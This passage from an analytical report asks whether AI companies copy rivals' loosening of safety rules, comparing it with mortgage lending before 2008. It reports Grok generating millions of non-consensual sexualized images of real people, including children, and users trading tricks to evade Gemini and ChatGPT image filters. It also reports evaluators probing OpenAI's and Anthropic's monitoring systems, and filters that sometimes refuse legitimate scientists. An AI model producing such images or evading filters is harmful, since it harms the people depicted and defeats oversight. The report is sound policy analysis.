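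## Did looser rules on sexual content and images of real people spread?

No single customer can dictate the rules for a consumer chatbot the way the Pentagon dictated its contract terms. Millions of people use these chatbots, and they notice at once when one starts producing something it used to refuse. The victim of a fake nude may complain the same day. xAI went further than its competitors in allowing sexual content and images of real people. If one company's example were enough to make its rivals loosen a limit, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic should have followed.

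### Pictures of real people

After xAI added an image generator to Grok in August 2024, users of Musk's social network X quickly filled the site with fake pictures of politicians and celebrities that other companies' tools would have refused to make. Two weeks later, Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again, having switched the feature off in February because the pictures were historically inaccurate. Gemini still refused to make photorealistic images of identifiable people, so Google wasn't copying xAI.

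OpenAI loosened its image rules on 25 March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, said the company was moving from blanket refusals to preventing particular harms. ChatGPT would now depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Jang argued that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what people may create. OpenAI kept tighter limits on nudity in pictures of real people.

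OpenAI could have been matching xAI, but Jang didn't mention rivals, and about two weeks earlier Google had given developers an experimental model that could edit photographs of real people. Better image models probably led both OpenAI and Google to allow such edits, since a tool for editing family photographs is useless if it refuses every face. OpenAI was stricter with Sora, the video app it launched that September. Users could put living people in videos only if those people consented, and OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King in October after his family complained.

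### Meta's rules for romantic chat

Meta loosened its rules without telling the public. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. According to the newspaper, Mark Zuckerberg wanted more engaging chatbots because he felt he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok. Meta called the newspaper's tests of its chatbots contrived.

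In August, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that let Meta's chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real, called those passages erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It then began training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

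If the Journal was right about Zuckerberg, competition for attention helped loosen Meta's rules. But the rivals he had in mind were social networks, and xAI had not yet released any companions for Meta to copy. Other AI companies hadn't seen Meta's rulebook, so they couldn't have copied it either.

### OpenAI plans erotica, then shelves it

xAI introduced its companions, animated characters that talk to the user, in July 2025. One of them, Ani, flirted with users and could appear in lingerie. A month later xAI released an image and video tool with a "Spicy" mode that allowed partial nudity.

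That August, an interviewer asked Sam Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He answered that OpenAI hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI had been considering such a change since at least May 2024, more than a year before xAI's Ani appeared, when it published a document saying it was exploring whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings. Given the timing of the announcement, xAI's example may have made the plan more attractive.

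Altman's reason was that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). He also said OpenAI had made ChatGPT so restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, and now had better ways to protect them. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

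This is a good argument for allowing written erotica. Adults can legally buy it in any bookshop, and a chatbot that refuses to help a novelist with a love scene protects nobody. According to Parameter, a small technology site, OpenAI's plan was limited to text, with explicit images, audio and video still forbidden. But unlike a novel, a chatbot answers, remembers and can encourage a lonely person to keep talking. Its operator also has to determine which users are adults.

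OpenAI's age checks still seemed weak a year later. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* describes tests in which the advocacy group Common Sense Media sent 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults. The testers repeatedly gave signs of being teenagers and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but never switched the accounts to its version for teenagers. The tests show that OpenAI couldn't rely on guessing ages from conversations, but not that children would have got into a mode for verified adults, which could require proof of age.

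OpenAI first postponed ChatGPT's adult mode from December to early 2026. In March it delayed the feature again, saying it had more urgent improvements to make, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

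OpenAI said it was holding back erotica in ChatGPT to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot reported that the company was also concentrating on other products, the same reason it gave for closing Sora that week. In September, ChatGPT still restricted erotica and the feature had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

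### Grok undresses real people

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs with Grok, and many used it to make images of women and children undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Musk at first reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

Two groups measured the scale separately.

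| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 11 days |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| What it counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women and children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives deliberately conservative figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help sort them. It counted 12,995 sexualized images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

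The group also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualized images of children. That estimate is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls it "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates what the sample can support. The group didn't check whether the people shown had consented, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The estimate of 3 million sexualized images is therefore not a count of victims, but even a small fraction of that number would be an enormous amount of abuse in less than two weeks.

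Altman's argument that adults should be free to read and write what they like doesn't give anyone the right to undress another person in a picture without their consent.

xAI retreated in stages. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. xAI and X also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened an investigation.

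xAI's retreat was incomplete, and it moved fastest where everyone could see the pictures. Grok's separate app still undressed real people after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualized images of people even when told that they hadn't consented. Ofcom did not announce until October that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with the app and barred companions such as Ani from explicit conversations, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

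Regulators have been slow to reach a decision. By October, Ofcom (2026) had finished gathering evidence but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, was still open in December.

### What the EU ban covers

The scandal led to a new law within seven months. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban undressing tools. The Council, which represents EU governments, and the European Parliament both added a ban in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reported in May that Parliament had refused to agree to the wider package without it.

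Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has forbidden companies to sell or offer an AI system meant to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also forbids a general-purpose system that can foreseeably and repeatedly do this, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and corrects misuse it learns of. Both rules also apply to child sexual abuse material. Users break the law only if they make such material on purpose. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

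The second test matters most for a chatbot like Grok, whose main purpose isn't to undress people. But the regulation doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult therefore falls outside the ban, although "put her in a bikini" was the request that made Grok notorious. The new ban probably wouldn't cover one of the best-known fakes, which showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, though other laws might.

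Enforcement of the EU ban has barely begun. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators.

### Who followed, and why most didn't

| Loosening | Response by rivals | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
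| xAI's image generator, August 2024 | OpenAI allowed pictures of public figures seven months later | Old refusals were too broad |
| Meta's romantic chat rules, exposed in 2025 | None is known to have followed, and Meta retreated | Meta called the passages on children erroneous |
| xAI's companions and Spicy mode, summer 2025 | OpenAI planned written erotica, then shelved it | Adults' freedom, then research and other priorities |
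| Grok's photo editing on X, December 2025 | None is known to have followed, and xAI partly retreated | No rival announced a comparable change |

Google and Anthropic aren't known to have loosened their bans on sexually explicit content in response to xAI. Anthropic had less reason to, because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images. WIRED reported in December 2025 that users were swapping tricks for getting Gemini and ChatGPT to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. Those tricks exploited weak filters, and Google and OpenAI had not decided to permit such pictures.

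OpenAI shelved erotica in March, before the EU agreed its ban, and the ban doesn't cover fiction, so the law can't explain the decision. The Grok scandal may have made investors and staff more nervous, but OpenAI had announced the first delay in mid-December, before the scandal began. OpenAI also announced the feature well before it was ready, which gave people inside and outside the company five months to object, whereas xAI's critics could object only after Grok had posted the pictures.

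The commercial pressure to loosen was also weaker than in the Pentagon's case. A company that refuses to write erotica may lose some subscribers, but there is no public evidence that many left ChatGPT for Grok. OpenAI also sells to employers and schools, which may prefer a tamer product. Altman's August remark suggests that he thought sexual content would help OpenAI grow, but by March the expected gain evidently didn't outweigh the objections and the work of checking ages.

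Visibility mattered most in the Grok case, because anyone could find the victims and count the images. It protects people less in private conversations, which is why Meta's rule on romantic chats with children lasted until journalists obtained the document. OpenAI has since become stricter about children. In November 2026 it announced a tool for detecting child sexual abuse images and 24-hour suspensions for users who ask ChatGPT for such material, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had never allowed that material, and eight state attorneys general had sued it the month before over other harms to users, including teenagers. This pressure from courts and the public pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction from xAI's example.

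## What does mortgage lending before 2008 show about competitive loosening?

American mortgage lenders sharply loosened their underwriting standards, the rules for deciding who may borrow, how much, and on what proof of income, between 2004 and 2007. Economists can study this period through records of tens of millions of loan applications, whereas the AI companies have made only a few dozen known rule changes. Economists also know that widespread defaults and a financial crisis followed the mortgage loosening.

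### From borrower to investor

A bank that keeps the loans it makes has a reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Securitization weakens that reason by dividing the work among several firms. *Competition and Crisis in Mortgage Securitization* (Simkovic, 2013) describes how a lender makes the loan, a servicing company collects the payments, and a securitizer buys many loans and bundles them into securities. Investors buy the securities and receive what the borrowers pay.

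A bank that funds long fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits can lose heavily when interest rates rise. Selling the loans moves that risk to professional investors, who may be better able to bear it. But a sale can also transfer the risk of default, usually to someone who knows less about the borrower.

Suppose a lender thinks a $200,000 loan has a one-in-ten chance of default, and that a default would cost the loan's owner $80,000. The lender's expected loss from keeping the loan is $8,000. A buyer who thinks the chance is one in twenty will take only $4,000 off the price to allow for defaults. The lender can therefore pass on the whole risk while paying for half of it, so it has little reason to spend money checking the borrower's income.

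Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large securitizers, used to keep mortgage lenders in check. Fannie Mae began as a government agency in 1938 and became a private company in 1968, and the government created Freddie Mac in 1970 to compete with it. Both guaranteed the loans they bundled, so they kept the default risk. They set national standards for the loans they would buy, and if a loan broke those standards and went bad, they could make the lender buy it back. They could also stop buying from a lender, which usually put that lender out of business.

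Private securitizers, mostly large banks, overtook Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2005. The private firms needed loans to bundle, so they checked smaller samples of what they bought and accepted many loans that broke their own rules. Lenders learned to put rejected loans into new bundles and submit them again.

### What lenders stopped asking for

A deposit protects whoever holds the loan, because the house can lose some value before the borrower owes more than it is worth. Lenders increasingly accepted no deposit. In an "80-20" arrangement, the borrower took one loan for 80% of the price and a second for the rest. If the house then lost a tenth of its value, selling it would not raise enough to repay both loans, though it would have been enough if the buyer had put down 20%.

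Lenders also asked for less proof of income. Alt-A loans, which required little documentation, rose from at most 3% of new lending before 2004 to 13% in 2006.

Pay-option mortgages let borrowers choose a monthly payment that did not cover the interest, and lenders added the unpaid interest to the debt. On a $300,000 loan at 7%, the interest is $1,750 a month, so a borrower who pays $1,000 adds $750 to the debt in the first month and slightly more each month after. If the debt may grow to 115% of the original loan, the borrower reaches that limit in a little over four years. Paying off the $345,000 over the rest of a 30-year term then costs about $2,400 a month.

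Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit records, rose from 7–8% of new lending in 2000–2003 to 18–20% in 2004–2006. Conventional loans of the kind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac normally bought fell from 62% in 2003 to 33% in 2006.

Federal bank examiners saw the same change. Simkovic cites their annual surveys, in which banks tightened mortgage standards from 2000 to 2003 and eased them from 2004 to 2007. The examiners found that banks eased their standards mainly because of competition. This finding is useful because the examiners had no obvious interest in excusing the banks, but it covered business loans as well as mortgages, and many of the riskiest mortgage lenders were not banks.

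The damage from loose lending was slow to appear. House prices rose until mid-2006, and while they were rising, a borrower who couldn't afford the payments could often sell the house or take out a new loan. Reckless lenders could therefore be hard to distinguish from careful lenders with more customers until prices fell.

### Countrywide and its competitors' products

Countrywide Financial was one of the largest mortgage lenders. In June 2009 the SEC (2009), the US securities regulator, charged its former chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, and two other former executives with misleading investors about the company's risks. According to the SEC's complaint, Countrywide had a "supermarket" strategy of widening its guidelines to match any product a competitor offered. Khuzami (2009), who led the SEC's enforcement division, also called it a "matching" strategy in *Statement at News Conference Announcing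 Fraud Charges Against Former Countrywide Executives*, and said it applied even to loans outside Countrywide's own written guidelines.

He added that Countrywide's chief credit risk officer had warned that the strategy turned the company's guidelines into a "composite of the riskiest products" offered elsewhere. Suppose one lender requires no deposit but insists on full proof of income, while another requires no proof of income but insists on a 20% deposit. A third lender that copies both terms, and lets customers combine them, will lend to people with no deposit and no proof of income, which neither competitor would do. Although it only matched its competitors' terms, its standards are now looser than theirs, and they may have to match it in turn.

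According to the SEC, Countrywide also made a growing number of loans as exceptions to its guidelines, even though such loans defaulted more often. In private emails, chief executive Mozilo called one profitable subprime product "toxic" and wrote that the company was "flying blind" on how its pay-option mortgages would perform. If those emails fairly reflect his views, Countrywide kept selling loans that he considered dangerous.

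No court found that any of this was true. Mozilo's lawyer insisted that the market understood the company's lending standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC suit accuses Mozilo of fraud*. The defence argued in a later filing that shareholders knew Countrywide's guidelines had expanded over time, according to HousingWire's *Countrywide CEO says SEC admits investors knew about risky lending*. The defence thus accepted that the company had loosened its standards, but disputed that the executives had hidden it.

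In September 2010 Judge John Walter refused to end the case without a trial. He noted that a judge doesn't weigh the evidence at that stage, according to National Mortgage News' *Mozilo's SEC Trial Set for October*. The executives settled on 15 October. Under the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Angelo Mozilo* (2010), Mozilo neither admitted nor denied the allegations and waived findings of fact. He owed a penalty of $22.5 million, plus $45 million in profits and interest, of which an earlier shareholder settlement covered $25 million. The SEC (2010) announced that he could never again be an officer or director of a public company. The other two executives paid much less, also without admitting anything.

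Banker & Tradesman's *Mozilo Settles Countrywide Case With SEC* reported that Walter thought the settlement reasonable because both sides would have faced "significant hurdles" at trial. The executives were charged with misleading investors, and copying competitors is not an offence, so even a verdict against them might not have shown why Countrywide loosened its standards.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac follow Wall Street

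Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were losing business to private securitizers that would buy riskier loans. Competition may not explain the whole loss, since regulators were also limiting the two companies' activity around then. But people inside Fannie Mae were worried about competitors. "We were concerned about losing relevance in the marketplace," its former chief business officer, Robert Levin, told the congressionally appointed Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, according to Courthouse News Service.

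Fannie Mae (2006) listed "Increase our penetration into subprime" among its corporate objectives for that year. According to Golobay's *Former Fannie CEO says poor credit judgments sank GSEs*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac explicitly changed their credit standards to win back market share after Wall Street began setting the market's standards in 2004.

The evidence of matching is stronger here than for any of the AI companies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loosened their standards after their rivals did, they were losing business to them, and a senior executive later said this had worried the company. The 2006 objective also comes from an internal document, where Fannie Mae had less reason to make excuses.

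Even so, the next objective on the same list was to increase lending to minority borrowers. Levin also told the commission that the government required Fannie Mae to finance more affordable housing than the market naturally produced. Buying a subprime loan could serve both purposes, so the documents don't show how much of the loosening came from competition alone.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never became as careless as their rivals. According to the commission's figures, which Simkovic cites, the average delinquency rate in 2008 was 6.2% for the two companies' loans and 28.3% for the subprime and Alt-A loans that private firms had securitized. This comparison overstates the difference, because the private figure includes only risky kinds of loan. But even among borrowers with credit scores below 660, privately securitized loans were more than four times as likely to be seriously delinquent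 as the two companies' loans.

The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, even though they had been safer than their competitors. An AI company could likewise stay more protective than its rivals, as OpenAI's competitor clause requires, and still loosen its restrictions too far.

### Did competition lower the standards?

In the most persuasive study of this question, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia, Deniz Igan and Luc Laeven, economists at the International Monetary Fund, compared more than 50 million mortgage applications across 387 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. They measured lending standards by the share of applications that lenders denied and by the size of loans relative to borrowers' incomes. They controlled for local incomes, unemployment, house-price growth and the share of loans that lenders securitized.

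Simkovic reports that established lenders lowered their standards after new competitors entered an area. In the subprime market, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of competitors (a fairly ordinary difference between cities) cut the denial rate by three percentage points, for example from 30% to about 27%. The effect is meaningful but probably too small to explain the whole collapse in standards.

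Comparing cities helps rule out causes common to all of them, because a change in interest rates or federal policy that affected every city equally can't explain why standards fell further in cities with more lenders. But new lenders presumably chose cities where they expected house prices to keep rising. If the established lenders expected the same, they might have loosened their standards even without the new competition. Controlling for past price growth only partly solves this problem, because expectations can differ between cities with the same past growth.

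Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of competitors on loan denials in the prime market, which serves borrowers with good credit. Simkovic suggests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which still bought many prime loans, kept lenders disciplined there. This supports his explanation that standards fell when lenders gained bargaining power over the firms that bought their loans. By 2004 the ten largest lenders made more than half of all mortgages, and lenders that had depended on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were moving into subprime loans, which they could sell to Wall Street.

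A mortgage lender can stay in business after losing one buyer for its loans if it has others. In the late 1990s, Fannie Mae discovered fraud at a lender called First Beneficial and stopped buying its loans, but didn't tell others about the fraud. First Beneficial continued to get funding through Ginnie Mae, a government agency, for several years.

Simkovic uses an index to measure Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's bargaining power over a lender. He divides the conventional share of the lender's own business, which shows how much the lender needs the two companies, by the lender's share of all conventional lending, which shows how much they need the lender. Suppose a lender makes $125 billion of loans, $100 billion of them conventional, in a conventional market of $1,000 billion. Its index is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. If it adds $75 billion of subprime loans, the index falls to 0.5 divided by 0.1,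 or 5. The index was low for the largest lenders from 2004 to 2007, when lenders made the worst loans.

That match in timing adds little support to Simkovic's argument about bargaining power, though the argument may still be right. The lender's conventional loans appear in both halves of the index calculation and cancel out, leaving the size of the whole conventional market divided by the lender's total lending. A lender with $200 billion of purely conventional loans would also score 5, even though it would depend entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The index also falls whenever lenders in general replace conventional loans with riskier ones, which is the change Simkovic wants to explain.

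Other economists have asked whether lenders became careless because they could sell their loans. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Benjamin Keys and three colleagues compared subprime borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. The two groups were almost identical, but lenders could sell loans to the higher-scoring group more easily. Among loans with little documentation, those to borrowers just above 620 defaulted roughly 10–25% more often than those to borrowers just below. Keys and his colleagues concluded that lenders had checked the higher-scoring borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

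Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed that conclusion. They argued that lenders, following guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, made it a rule to examine applications less closely above 620 because those borrowers seemed safer. Defaults also jumped at 620 among some loans that were no easier to sell above that cutoff. In a passage that Simkovic quotes, Bubb and Kaufman treat such cutoffs as evidence that large securitizers could influence how lenders screened borrowers. If they are right, the jump in defaults at 620 is weak evidence about whether selling loans made lenders careless.

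Competition can also make rating agencies' warnings to investors less reliable. These agencies judge how likely a debt is to default, and the company selling the debt usually pays for the rating. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults. The study covered corporate debt, so it is only indirect evidence about mortgage securities, but sellers of those securities who can choose among agencies have the same reason to prefer a generous one.

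### Shared optimism and housing policy

Three economists in the Federal Reserve system, Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, think the main cause was a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. A loan without a deposit looks fairly safe to someone who expects the house to gain 10% in value in a year. Investment-bank analysts in 2005 predicted heavy losses on subprime loans if prices fell, but thought a large fall unlikely. Many financial firms also kept large mortgage investments and lost a lot of money on them. Firms that knew the loans were bad and only wanted to pass them on would presumably have kept fewer. Countrywide still held a portfolio of the pay-option loans that worried Mozilo.

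Shared optimism is a common cause, in the sense used for AI companies. Simkovic answers that several economists were already warning that houses were overpriced, and that assuming prices would keep rising was itself a loosening of standards. This is a reasonable criticism of the lenders, but it doesn't show that competition made them assume prices would rise. He also cites Geetesh Bhardwaj and Rajdeep Sengupta, who found that credit scores among subprime borrowers improved from 2004 to 2006, and that falling house prices could explain many of the later defaults.

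Competition and optimism could easily have worked together. A lender that doubted the boom and kept requiring down payments would have lost customers to more optimistic lenders for several years before prices fell, and could have gone out of business in that time despite being right about house prices.

Wallison, who dissented from the commission's report, blamed government housing policy for the crisis. He argued that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used affordable-housing requirements from 1992, along with its control over the Federal Housing Administration, to make lenders compete for borrowers with lower incomes. He wrote that the crisis "would never have occurred" without this policy, according to HousingWire's *Wallison singles out US housing policy causing financial crisis*.

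Timing is a problem for this argument, because the requirements date from 1992 and the sharpest loosening began in 2004. HUD raised its targets over the years, but the private securitizers that led the move into subprime had no targets. The commission's majority concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had followed Wall Street. Levin's testimony suggests that policy could still have given the two companies another reason to follow.

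Wallison's explanation also relies on competition. The FCIC's *Dissenting Statement* describes how policy set Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac against the Federal Housing Administration in "a contest to lower mortgage standards". In this account, the government started the contest and the rivals then pushed each other to lower standards further. Three other dissenting commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, blamed both badly designed housing policy and risky lending by poorly regulated firms. Their combined explanation fits the evidence better than either cause alone.

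### How far does the comparison with AI go?

None of these economists was writing about AI, so the comparison below is an inference from their work.

| Feature | Mortgages, 2004–2007 | AI companies since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | Borrowers, investors, some lenders and eventually taxpayers | Customers for faulty products, mostly outsiders for misuse |
| When does harm appear? | Months or years after the loan | Days for public images, much later or never for other harms |
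| Can rivals see the terms? | Countrywide allegedly matched competitors' products | Published policies, but few contracts or testing times |
| How many firms? | Many lenders, with ten making over half the loans by 2004 | Five main developers |
| How many transactions? | Tens of millions of applications | A few dozen known rule changes |
| Does the buyer demand loosening? | Private securitizers accepted riskier loans, and housing policy may have encouraged them | The Pentagon did; there is much less evidence for other customers |

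Shortened testing before release is probably the closest parallel in AI to careless mortgage lending. A developer that tests for less time saves that time immediately, while any fault it missed may not appear for months, if ever. Until then, outsiders can't easily tell it from a more careful developer, just as investors couldn't easily tell careless lenders from careful ones while house prices rose. But no AI company is known to have shortened its testing because a rival did.

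The people harmed by an AI company have less power to stop it than mortgage investors had to stop lenders. Once investors saw the defaults, they could refuse to buy more securities, and when they did, private securitization collapsed within months. A woman whose photo Grok has edited to undress her can complain or sue, but she can't cut off the company's money by refusing to buy, as the investors could. However, an AI developer can't sell its model to investors the way lenders sold their loans, so it may still lose business when the model fails its customers.

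The effects of looser AI safety frameworks may also be harder to measure than those of looser mortgage lending. Lenders made so many loans that economists could compare those from 2003 with those from 2006 and see how much worse the later ones performed. But if a weaker safety framework raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, there will most likely be no catastrophe for many years either way. Developers could therefore keep loosening their frameworks without seeing evidence that they had made a mistake.

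In both markets, companies can know more about how their competitors have loosened restrictions than outsiders do. If the SEC was right, Countrywide knew its competitors' products well enough to copy them, while its own investors didn't know how risky its loans had become. Similarly, when an AI company makes a private deal, a competitor may learn the terms from a shared customer while the public sees only a general policy.

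The mortgage results are hard to apply to AI because the mortgage market had many more firms. Lenders could loosen their standards one application at a time, and a single loan hardly changed the market, whereas a change by one of five AI developers can matter a great deal, and its rivals can foresee it or plan around it. xAI's late entry with looser rules is a rough test of Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' finding about new entrants. Most of xAI's established competitors didn't follow it on sexual content and images of real people.

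No AI company is known to have adopted a general policy of matching its competitors, like the one the SEC alleged at Countrywide. But if several companies used their competitor clauses, the risk officer's warning would apply to them too. A developer might copy one rival's weak security and another's weak filters, and end up less safe than either.

The study of rating agencies raises a similar concern about outside testers. AI developers decide which testers get early access to their models. If many testers competed for that access, a developer could favor those that asked for less time or wrote gentler reports. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about treating more outside testers as a safeguard in itself.

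The comparison with mortgage lending is weakest for military use of AI. Almost everyone agrees that a mortgage the borrower can't repay is a bad loan, and the default shows it. But people disagree about whether it is harmful to let an army use AI for intelligence analysis, and no later event will settle that question the way a default does. Dropping a restriction on such work is still a loosening, but it may not be a mistake, so we can't use the losses of 2008 to predict how it will turn out.

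A large buyer can keep standards high or push them down, depending on what it wants. When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were powerful enough to refuse bad loans, lenders kept higher standards, and those standards fell as other buyers appeared. The Pentagon had similar power over companies that wanted its contracts, but used it to remove restrictions. If Wallison is right that housing policy drove the loosening, the mortgage case looks more like the "any lawful use" contracts. If Simkovic is right that standards fell because buyers had lost their power, the case is little guide to those contracts, since the Pentagon was a powerful buyer.

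## Do stricter practices spread between rivals as readily as looser ones?

Since 2023, AI companies have sometimes adopted safety frameworks, added safeguards against biological misuse or given outside evaluators access after a rival did. If precautions spread as easily as loosenings, competition doesn't have to end in a race to the bottom. But a company that follows a rival in this way may be responding to a government or to its own test results, so each case needs the same scrutiny as a loosening.

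### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, did so in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic.

OpenAI may well have copied Anthropic's idea, since no law required a framework and OpenAI's had the same basic structure of thresholds, tests and responses. But OpenAI was also tracking persuasion, which Anthropic had left out and which is one of four tracked dangers listed in OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). OpenAI sent that document to the American standards agency, which was seeking advice under President Biden's executive order on AI, so having a framework also gave the company something to show the government.

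Government pressure better explains why Meta and xAI published safety frameworks. Both had gone without one for more than a year while competitors had theirs, then published in the month of the deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit. xAI published only a draft. In May it missed its own deadline for a safety report, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. It released its full framework in August.

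The frameworks spread further than their best provisions did. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the strongest version of every provision in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, compared with 34% for the best actual framework. For example, if one company scores 60% for security and nothing for audits, and another scores the reverse, each averages 30%. Both could reach 60% by copying the other's stronger area.

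The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks those decisions, where the combined score was 75% and the median 20%. Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in some detail, but its four main rivals got no credit for such a post. Appointing one executive costs much less than delaying a model, and Anthropic's description was public, so neither expense nor ignorance is a good excuse. Still, the scores measure only what a document commits a company to do, so a rival that had such an executive but didn't mention it would have received no credit.

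### Safeguards against biological misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In July OpenAI added stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), multiple companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

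OpenAI had been studying this danger for a long time, so the two-month gap may not reflect quick imitation. By February 2024 it had tested whether GPT-4 helped biology experts and students find information about creating biological threats. It randomly assigned half of them to use only existing sources, such as the internet, and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The company's framework already called for safeguards if a later model helped much more.

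OpenAI would probably have acted in 2025 even without Anthropic's example. Both companies had models of similar ability, had written down in advance what they would do once their models became that capable, and reached that point at about the same time. Anthropic's decision may have made it harder for OpenAI to wait for proof of danger, but there is no direct evidence of that.

This case is also evidence that frameworks can be more than empty documents. A framework that was easy to publish in 2023 led two years later to a real restriction on a product. The filters against biological misuse use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate questions from scientists.

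### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman made the same commitment on evaluators for OpenAI that day, promising them "employee-like access". This is the clearest case since 2023 of one AI company matching another's change, because Altman was publicly answering Amodei's promise.

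The practice wasn't entirely new to either company. METR had already attacked Anthropic's monitoring system from the inside in March. A similar pilot at OpenAI, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood, ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, had also given METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI might have expanded this work anyway, though perhaps without promising so much.

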